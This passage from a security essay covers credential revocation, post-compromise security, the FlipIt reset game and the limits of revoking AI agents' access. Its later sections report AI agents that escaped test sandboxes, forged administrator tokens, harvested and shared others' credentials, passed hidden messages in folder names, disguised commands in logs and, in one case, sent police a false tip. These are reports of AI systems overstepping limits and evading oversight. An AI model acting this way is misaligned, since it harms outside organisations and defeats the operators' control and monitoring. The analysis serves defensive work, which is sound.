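Many of the failed evictions described so far involved mistakes that a more careful team might have avoided, such as when Cloudflare overlooked four credentials. But part of the difficulty would remain even if the defenders made no mistakes. If an intruder has copied every secret that a server holds, no message can prove to a distant verifier that the server, rather than the intruder, sent it.

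### Two holders of the same secrets

Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, gives the example of Alice, who wants to talk to her bank after an intruder has learned the bank's private key. If Alice sends a random number to be signed, the intruder can sign it as well as the bank can. If the bank has to choose a new random number, the intruder can choose one too. Either of them could have sent any reply Alice receives, so she can't tell from the replies which one she is talking to.

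Adding more tests doesn't help. Alice might also ask for a code word she and the bank agreed on last year, but the bank's computers store it, so the intruder has it.

The argument applies only if the intruder has everything, and most of the intruders in the earlier cases did not. Recovery depends on having something the intruder lacks. For example, a company whose AD FS signing key was stolen may still have an administrator's password that the intruder never saw, and can use it to make Entra ID stop trusting the old key.

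*On post-compromise security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) says that a protocol has post-compromise security if Alice has some guarantee about her communication with Bob even after an intruder has compromised Bob's secrets. Earlier formal definitions excluded this case because it was considered hopeless.

*Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) expresses the property as a condition on times. Suppose the connection between Alice and Bob recovers at time k, and Alice sends a message at a later time i. If the intruder knows the key that protects the message, another compromise must have happened at some time l > k. This is close to what eviction means, since an intruder who has access after the recovery must have broken in again.

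Garratt accepts that no protocol can restore security after an unrestricted compromise of Bob. There are two ways to recover, and both require that the intruder's access was limited.

### A key the intruder could use but not copy

Suppose Bob keeps his key in a hardware security module, which signs messages without releasing the key, and an intruder controls his computer for a week. The intruder can pass as Bob during that week but can't produce new signatures after Bob regains control, so Alice can then trust Bob's signatures again.

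This works only if the protocol is well designed, because the intruder may have saved some signatures. Garratt describes a simple protocol in which each side signs a value it chooses and sends it to the other. During the week with Bob's computer, the intruder can choose a value, have Bob's device sign it, and save the result to present to Alice months later. To prevent this, Alice can send a new random number each time and accept only a signature that covers it, since the intruder could not have known that number during that week.

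Real protocols have lacked this protection. Garratt found it missing from a proposal for TLS 1.3, which secures connections to websites. In QUIC, Google's protocol for the same purpose, a server could sign values that did not depend on the client's request, so an attacker could prepare signatures in advance.

Sign-in tokens generally rely on an expiry time instead of a new random number from the verifier. If an intruder makes a signing server issue a token that lasts a month, and the verifier accepts that lifetime, the token can remain valid after the intruder loses control of the server.

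### An exchange the intruder missed

Recovery is also possible when the intruder has copied everything, including the long-term key, but then misses one exchange between Alice and Bob. It relies on Diffie–Hellman, in which each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Both can then compute the same new secret, but someone who sees only the two values can't.

On Monday, an intruder copies everything on Bob's phone, including his long-term key and a secret v that he shares with Alice, and then loses access to the phone. On Tuesday, Alice and Bob exchange messages. Their phones create a new secret by Diffie–Hellman, combine it with v to make a replacement, and delete v. On Wednesday, the intruder tries to impersonate Bob, but Alice's phone requires proof of the replacement secret, which the intruder doesn't have.

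In slides titled *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, Garratt says an intruder facing such a protocol has to attack immediately after taking the keys and keep attacking. Only listening on Tuesday would not have been enough. If the intruder had impersonated Bob on Tuesday, the protocol would have shut Bob out, because the intruder would share the new secret with Alice and Bob would have only the old one. Bob might at least discover the problem when Alice's phone rejected him.

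In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues measure the damage by how many messages a compromise exposes before the connection recovers. But the recovery protects only the connection, so if the intruder's software is still on Bob's phone, it can copy each new secret as the phone creates it.

The protocol also has to be stateful, meaning that each side keeps something from the last exchange. The sign-in systems in the earlier cases mostly do not work this way. Microsoft 365 checks an assertion against the AD FS public key, and AD FS does not have to show that it holds a secret from earlier sign-ins. Employees can therefore sign in normally for months while a thief's copy of the key works as well as before.

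The messaging app Signal updates a shared secret in this way. Garratt's slides report a proof that Signal's protocol has post-compromise security, but the proof did not cover the app's code or people who use several devices. TextSecure, Signal's predecessor, also changed its keys, but features meant to make it easier to use let anyone with a user's long-term key impersonate that user.

Researchers have proved that the mechanisms in apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage provide forms of post-compromise security, but according to *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (2025), those proofs don't carry over to what users experience, possibly because the apps also have to be usable. For example, an app has to let people start again after losing a phone. If a user can do so with only a long-term key restored from a backup, an intruder with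 a copy of that key can too.

### Recovery with help from other machines

*Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins* (Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg, 2000), first presented in 1997, studies a related problem. In its model, an intruder can tamper with the messages between servers on a network, and from time to time breaks into a server, reads its secrets and perhaps changes them. After the intruder leaves, the server needs a way to prove its identity to the others again.

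An intruder who has left a server but kept its keys can block the server's messages and continue to impersonate it to the other servers. The server can't fix this by announcing a new public key signed with its old key, because the intruder can use the old key to sign a different one. Signed confirmations from the other servers don't help either. While inside, the intruder could have replaced the server's stored copies of their public keys with false ones, and could then forge the confirmations.

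Canetti and colleagues solve this by giving the network a joint signing key and dividing it into shares, so that no single server holds the whole key. At regular intervals the servers do the following:

1. Each server creates a new pair of keys for itself, using new random numbers.
2. It asks the others to certify its new public key. They can sign the certificate only if enough of them take part.
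3. It checks the certificate against the network's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can alter.
4. The servers replace their shares of the joint key and erase the old ones.

A server that can't get a certificate raises an alert, so its operators learn that someone may be impersonating it.

For example, suppose there are five servers and any three can sign together. An intruder copies the shares of two servers in January. The servers replace all their shares on 1 February, and the intruder then copies the new shares of two other servers. The intruder has now broken into four of the five servers but still can't sign, because the January shares don't work with the February ones. If the intruder had copied three shares in January, the scheme would have failed.

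The scheme requires both the network's public key and the recovery program to be in read-only memory, since an intruder who could rewrite the program could prevent the recovery. A majority of the servers must escape compromise in each period, and enough of the links between them must work properly. Each server must also erase its old share completely, because one server's failure to do so can endanger all of them.

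The machine also needs new random numbers to recover. Canetti and Herzberg, in *Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults*, point out that a departing intruder knows everything in the machine's memory. The intruder could therefore work out any new key that the machine calculated only from what was already there.

A Windows domain doesn't meet the majority condition, because each ordinary domain controller holds the whole krbtgt key and an intruder needs to compromise only one. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that distribute keys from a central server, where the operator has to reissue every key that depends on the master key if someone steals it. Dividing the secret among several servers avoids this when only one of them is compromised.

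### FlipIt, a game of repeated takeovers

These results address whether recovery is possible at all. Even if it is, the intruder may break in again, so the defender must decide how often to reset. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game. Three of the four researchers worked at the laboratory of RSA, the security company that suffered the 2011 break-in.

In one game-theory model, a defender and an intruder compete for one resource, such as a password or a whole network. Either can take it at any time by making a move. Neither can see the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource minus a penalty for the moves they make.

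In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and start at random times. Suppose the defender resets a password every 30 days and the intruder steals it every 60. The intruder then steals it in half of the 30-day periods. Each theft is equally likely to come at any point in the period, so the intruder holds the password for an average of 15 days before the next reset. Across all periods, that averages 7.5 days out of every 30, or a quarter of the time.

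More generally, suppose the defender moves at rate d and the intruder at rate a. If the intruder is slower, they move in a fraction a/d of the defender's intervals and hold the resource for half of each such interval on average, so their share of the time is a/(2d). If the intruder is faster, the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the defender d/(2a) and the intruder 1 − d/(2a). An intruder who moves four times as often as the defender therefore holds the resource for 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues derive the same formulas.

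| Defender resets every | Intruder steals again every | Intruder's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 days | 12.5% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 7.5 days | 87.5% |

The costs determine how often each player should move. If a theft costs the intruder twice as much as a reset costs the defender, the game settles with the intruder moving half as often as the defender and holding the resource a quarter of the time. Neither player can then do better by changing only its own pace.

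A defender who resets the password often enough can make the intruder give up. Suppose stealing the password takes as much effort as ten days of access is worth to the intruder. If the defender resets it every 19 days, each theft gives the intruder 9.5 days of access on average, which isn't worth the effort. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make resets easy enough to do often.

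Regular resets work less well if the intruder can tell when they happen. An intruder can check whether a password has changed by trying to sign in, but a defender who resets it doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen the old one. If the intruder knows resets happen every 30 days, they can steal the new password just after each one and have a working password almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can avoid this by resetting at random intervals, so that knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the intruder predict the next. An intruder who can freely test the password every hour would still notice each reset within an hour.

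Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password policies and key rotation. The game suits cases where an intruder wants lasting control. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this from a one-time mission, such as copying a customer database.

### When a reset is only partial

In FlipIt, every move by the defender takes back the whole resource. Resetting one password is not such a move if the intruder also has a service account. In the earlier model of held and makeable credentials, the intruder could use that account to replace the lost password.

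Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant that allows for incomplete resets. In it, a defender can patch a machine or, with more effort, reinstall its software, but patching does not remove an intruder who got in through a flaw nobody else knew about.

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources. In one version, the intruder controls the system whenever they hold at least one resource. Suppose there are six credentials, and the intruder holds each for a quarter of the time, independently of the others. The defender holds all six for (3/4)⁶ of the time, or about 18%, so the intruder has some way in for the other 82%.

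Resetting the credentials together helps the defender keep control of all of them. Suppose both sides move at random times and at the same average rate for each of the six credentials. If the defender resets each credential separately, the formulas of Laszka and colleagues imply that the defender holds all six for (1/2)⁶ of the time, or about 1.6%. If the defender resets all six together at that same rate, which takes the same number of resets, the figure rises to 1/7, or about 14%. This supports carrying out an eviction as a single operation, though separate schedules may work better if some credentials take much more effort to reset than others.

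Even these figures are probably too favourable to the defender, because the intruder in this game has to steal each credential separately. A real intruder with an administrator's password might replace the other five in minutes with almost no effort. Frequent resets would not make that intruder give up, since the argument for giving up holds only if each return takes a lot of effort.

### Proof that does not travel over the network

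The impossibility argument covers only what Alice can learn from messages. She could also visit her bank and collect its new public key in person. An intruder on another continent can't impersonate the bank there, even with all of its secrets.

Canetti and colleagues similarly rely on physical access. They suggest keeping the recovery program and the network's public key on a backup tape or CD-ROM, which the machine reads at each refresh. They also point out that once an alert reveals an attack, system managers are well equipped to regain control. A server being rebuilt from clean media also doesn't have to prove its identity, because the person holding the disc already knows which machine it is.

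Disconnecting a network from the internet, as CISA told SolarWinds victims to do, can create the exchange that the intruder misses. Staff can set new secrets while the intruder is cut off, provided no hidden program is recording those secrets.

Physical access is less useful to a company that keeps all its accounts in the cloud, because its staff can't use a disc on the servers in Microsoft's data centre. If an intruder has taken over every administrator account, the company has to persuade Microsoft's support staff that it is the real customer, perhaps with contracts and old invoices. An intruder who has spent months reading the company's mail may also have copies of these documents.

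## Stopping any actor by revoking its credentials

Organisations also revoke credentials when nobody has broken in. They close an employee's account when she resigns, a contractor's when the work ends and a program's when they retire it. In principle, they could stop any actor this way, including an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. If the agent did something unwanted, its operator could cancel its credentials, and every system would reject its requests from then on.

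The proposal needs four premises:

1. Everything the actor can do passes a check that the person stopping it controls.
2. That person can list all of the actor's credentials, or invalidate whole categories of them without a list.
3. The refusal reaches every verifier before the actor makes or finds another credential.
4. The actor has no hold over the issuer or over the channel that carries the revocation.

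For most departing employees, all four are close enough to the truth. A clerk who resigns has one account, can't change the directory and doesn't try to get back in.

The intruders described earlier were harder to stop. When Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read the State Department's mail, Microsoft, not the department, controlled the check that accepted them. Cloudflare tried to replace every credential exposed in the Okta breach but mistakenly left four in place. Trivy's team replaced its credentials over a few days, which may have let the attackers use an old credential to copy the new ones. Storm-0501 had Global Administrator rights, which let it add its own issuer and would have let it reset the passwords of the people trying to remove it. Revocation also doesn't affect access that needs no further check, such as data the actor has already copied.

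The most serious of these failures is when the actor controls the issuer, because it can then issue itself a new credential after each revocation. A company with an incomplete list can revoke whole categories, and one with slow verifiers can disconnect them for a while, but neither step helps for long against an actor that controls the issuer.

### The operator's advantage

It is fair to object that these failed evictions are poor evidence about actors that somebody deployed on purpose. The defenders were all victims. Cloudflare, for example, didn't choose which credentials its intruder would hold and had to work that out afterwards. An operator who deploys an actor chooses its credentials on the first day, and can limit them, write them down and keep the actor away from the issuer. The operator can also switch off the machine that an AI agent runs on, while a company can't switch off a remote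 intruder's machine.

The objection is largely right. Suppose a company gives an agent one credential that expires after an hour and can only read invoices, on a machine that can reach only the invoice system. In the earlier model, H contains one item and M(H) contains almost nothing else, so revoking that credential stops the agent.

The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more useful. An agent that answers mail, changes code and installs software needs rights in several systems, and some of those rights let it create new credentials. The operator's list also includes only the credentials the operator issued, so it would omit a password that a colleague left in a shared file the agent can read.

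### Measures to take in advance

After its inquiry into Storm-0558, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended protections for all cloud providers. The Board considered them feasible because each was already used by at least one major provider. Several would also help an operator stay able to stop an actor.

The simplest protection is to give the actor no right to issue credentials or change trust relationships. The actor then can't create an account, add a secret to an application or register a new issuer. The operator also has to turn off rights that ordinary accounts often have, such as the right to enroll a phone or approve an outside application. The restriction fails if the software enforcing it has a flaw that lets a low-privilege account become an administrator.

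A hardware security module stops an actor from leaving with a copy of a signing key, but the actor can still misuse the key while controlling the signing service. The Board accepts that such hardware may not be practical at some scales, and recommends at least keeping keys in an isolated system that releases as little as possible. It also suggests separate keys for separate customers, so that a thief with one key can't enter everyone's accounts.

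Most tokens work for whoever holds them. A bound token also requires a second secret, which stays on one device. Under DPoP, a standard that the Board recommends, the device uses this secret to sign a new proof for each request. Amazon's cloud is stricter, because each signed request can authorise only the action it was signed for. Binding makes a token useless to someone who copies it to another machine, but it doesn't restrain an actor working on the device that holds the secret, where an operator's own agent normally runs. A thief with the issuer's signing key could also forge a token bound to their own device.

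Short lifetimes also make old credentials expire even if the operator has forgotten them, but they don't stop an actor who can renew or forge a token.

Live revocation signals shorten the wait. The Board recommends Shared Signals, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, which develops widely used sign-in standards. It lets one service warn another that a session has become risky, much as Microsoft's continuous access evaluation does among Microsoft's own services. A service that hasn't adopted the standard won't receive the warning, and no service can send one until somebody detects the misuse.

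A service can detect forged tokens if it records every token it issues. Google rebuilt its identity system after hackers attacked it in 2009, and now records as many credentials as it can in a database when it issues them. A verifier that checks the database can refuse a token that has a genuine signature but no entry. Many large systems gave up this kind of central record for the sake of speed, but Google's experience suggests that at least some services can tolerate slower checks. The Board notes that the method can't cover outside services that rely on a cloud provider for sign-in.

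The Board also wants providers to link all the tokens that descend from one sign-in and show the links in customers' logs, so that a defender who found one bad token could find the others. It wants providers to log every access to a signing key and keep those logs for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years after it expires. That minimum might not have been enough for Storm-0558. The stolen key's certificate expired in April 2021, so the two years would have ended about two months before the State Department noticed the intrusion. The logs would still have been available if Microsoft had counted the two years from the last day its systems accepted the key. The Board suggests keeping some valuable logs for ten years.

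Administering the issuer separately means that different people run it, using accounts and machines that aren't used for other systems. An actor who gains administrator access to the mail system then gains no power over sign-in. The separation fails if both systems depend on the same backup server or password store. Separation is also hard for a small company where two people run everything.

Finally, the operator can rehearse rotation. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically, for example every month, and monitoring the process. A team that does this regularly should know which services break when a key changes. It also has to practise removing the old key immediately, which routine rotation doesn't involve. Rotation still fails if the actor can read the new key, however well the team has rehearsed it.

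These protections work best on credentials the operator issued. In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had used credentials nobody had given them.

### OpenAI's agents and the package store

OpenAI says in its technical report on the case that it was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and many of them used the same credential for it.

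On 26 June, agents used that credential and a flaw in the store's software to obtain an administrator's token, then created two administrator accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Responders discovered the compromise on 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had made the store unavailable. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt store no longer gave new workloads the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the flawed route. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

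OpenAI attributes the second escape to a separate flaw. The revocation may therefore have worked, in that the agents had to break out again, but it delayed them by only about two days. OpenAI had changed the credentials and closed one escape route, but similar agents still had similar tasks and access to the same kind of store.

The agents also resumed leaving one another messages, which they had been doing in the store since May. Fortune (2026) reports that in early July OpenAI took away their ability to post these, and that they then began writing messages in folder names. This required only the basic permissions they needed to install software, so OpenAI couldn't have removed those permissions without also preventing legitimate work. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents were using the earlier message board, and believes that this training, which revoking a credential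 can't undo, had rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

From 9 July, the agents gathered credentials that OpenAI had never issued, starting with a leaked login for an outside storage service. The next day, one agent found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and posted them for the other agents. Agents used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's own systems and took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messages. They also used signing material from those systems to forge a token and download a private file.

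On 13 July, agents copied the signing key of OpenAI's package store and forged an administrator's token. Six days later, agents running a different model found the stolen key material where earlier agents had left it and made themselves administrators too. OpenAI points out that they didn't need a hidden program to keep their access, because they could make new credentials at any time. A golden ticket gives a human intruder the same advantage, but here the later agents used a key that other agents had stolen.

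All four premises had failed by then. Agents had escaped through flaws that let them bypass checks, and had used credentials that OpenAI could not have listed. They found new credentials faster than anyone revoked the old ones, and they held an issuer's signing key. On 19 July, they also read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

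The case is a harsh test of the operator's advantage because OpenAI had not fully used it. Many agents shared one credential, and code running inside the store could read its signing key. Keeping the key in suitable hardware would probably have prevented the reuse on 19 July. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see what each agent was doing, but they would not have stopped agents from using passwords other people had leaked.

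### What ended the access

The last recorded action at Hugging Face came on 13 July, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

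Some of the agents had already stopped for another reason. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they don't know why. The fall in activity is therefore only weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences alone had stopped the attack.

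OpenAI's agents lost their remaining access when the company shut them down. After another alert on 19 July, responders began shutting down the tests. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, blocked the test from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of internal models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that it had missed, just as Cloudflare had missed a service account.

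Revocation was part of this response too. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates its start to 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. The Decoder reports that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

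Nobody outside the companies can tell from the public accounts how much of the access would have survived the revocation if the agents had kept running. OpenAI does not say which of the 956 secrets it replaced or when, or whether the owners of the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials cancelled them. In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not identify the credentials it revoked. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the repairs or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

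### Claude and credentials found in public

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet and entered the real systems of outside organisations. In one case, Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials after 15 real systems installed a package it had put online (Fortune, 2026). The organisations had no reason to revoke anything during the intrusions, because none of them had noticed before Anthropic told them (Fortune, 2026).

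In a fourth case, a model found a stored password on an outside system and used it to become an administrator. SecurityWeek reports that it then collected more credentials and changed account settings to make the system easier to reach. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget, a limit that worked without anyone having to know which credentials the model held.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a broader set of unintended actions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases in which Claude used access tokens to reach public data that people normally pay for. One token was in the settings that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and the other came from a state agency's dashboard, which gives one to any visitor. Revoking either token would have achieved little, because the next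 visit could supply another. To prevent this access, the agencies would have had to change what the tokens allow.

Other actions required no credential. In July, Claude sent a police department a false tip about a murder through a public web form. Anthropic discovered the submission in late September, so even a way to stop the model instantly would have come too late.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also reports that Anthropic took some tests offline and changed its web tools to block unsafe actions. All these measures limit what Anthropic's models can reach or do. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried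 out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that the company had told officials the activity was over.

Cutting an agent's internet access covers both found credentials and open web forms, but it also prevents the agent from doing much of the work that people want agents for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower control, an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can stop an agent whose credentials are all still valid, provided that it detects the attempt.

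### How agents differ from human intruders

Agents can work very fast. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, only slightly longer than the ten hours a company should wait between two resets of a krbtgt password. Noze reports about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them on a single day. At that day's average of more than 360 actions an hour, a one-hour token could cover hundreds of actions after the issuer stopped renewing it. The 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups suggest that humans using automated tools are fast too.

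The number of agents makes a bigger difference. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose an operator revokes a credential these 700 agents share, and each has a 1% chance of finding a replacement in the next hour. A single agent would probably fail, but if all 700 search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If that agent posts the replacement, the others can use it too.

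The agents did share in this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Wijk and colleagues found that some even risked failing their own tests by running experiments to gather information for the group. Human gangs can cooperate like this, but few have 700 members who can all start using a stolen password within minutes.

Agents can also make an operator's records less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A record of issued credentials is safer if the issuer keeps it and the agent can't write to it.

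Spies want to keep their access so they can go on collecting information, but it is less clear whether agents try to stay. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face believed the agents' whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Under either explanation, access was a means to finish a task. One of Anthropic's models stopped on its own after concluding that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise. The model in the fourth case had first tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test prevented it.

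An agent that isn't trying to stay can still be hard to remove if it treats a refusal as another obstacle to get around. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that looked for other ways in were mostly those that could not finish. If an operator cancels an agent's credential but leaves its task running, the agent may search for another. It is safer to stop the task first and revoke the credentials immediately afterwards, before another agent can pick them up.

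These cases probably exaggerate the danger from an ordinary office assistant, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safeguards turned off. In a later experiment, it found that the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. A company running a million tasks could still see some attempts.

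### Proposals for agent identity

Standards bodies are still working out how to identify AI agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* is a draft concept paper from February 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked companies and officials how to identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision. The proposed project would adapt existing identity systems.

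*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, so companies don't yet have a finished standard to follow.

Astral (2026), in *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, approves of the draft's focus on standards that businesses already use. These include OAuth, OpenID Connect (which adds sign-in to OAuth) and SPIFFE (which gives programs their own identities). If each agent has its own identity, an operator can cancel one agent's access without cutting off the others, which is difficult when they share a credential. Astral also wants NIST to include decentralised identity standards. These could help agents work across organisations, but revocation would then have to reach verifiers that no single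 operator controls.

The OpenID Foundation's existing Shared Signals standard was not designed for agents, but a company could use it to warn other services about an agent's session as it would about an employee's. The Review Board also asked the foundation and other standards bodies to add guidance on key rotation, records of issuance, links between tokens and limits on what each key can sign. If an agent opens sessions at ten companies, the links between tokens could be the only practical way to list all of those sessions.

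SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI doesn't change the remedy, because once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends minimal rights, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. This is good advice for the owners of those credentials, but an agent's operator can't follow it for them and can only restrict where the agent can use any credentials it finds.

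In one response to NIST, the company Project Navi proposes separating the agent from its credentials. The agent is untrusted. A protected program called a broker grants it temporary permissions, and a third program with greater rights carries out the work. People approve some requests. The operator would stop the agent by telling the broker to grant nothing more, without having to find every verifier.

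The broker would need very strong protection, because an agent that took control of it could approve its own requests. OpenAI had also put an intermediary, its package store, between the agents and the public internet so that the agents could install software without connecting directly. The package store became the agents' main way out to the internet.
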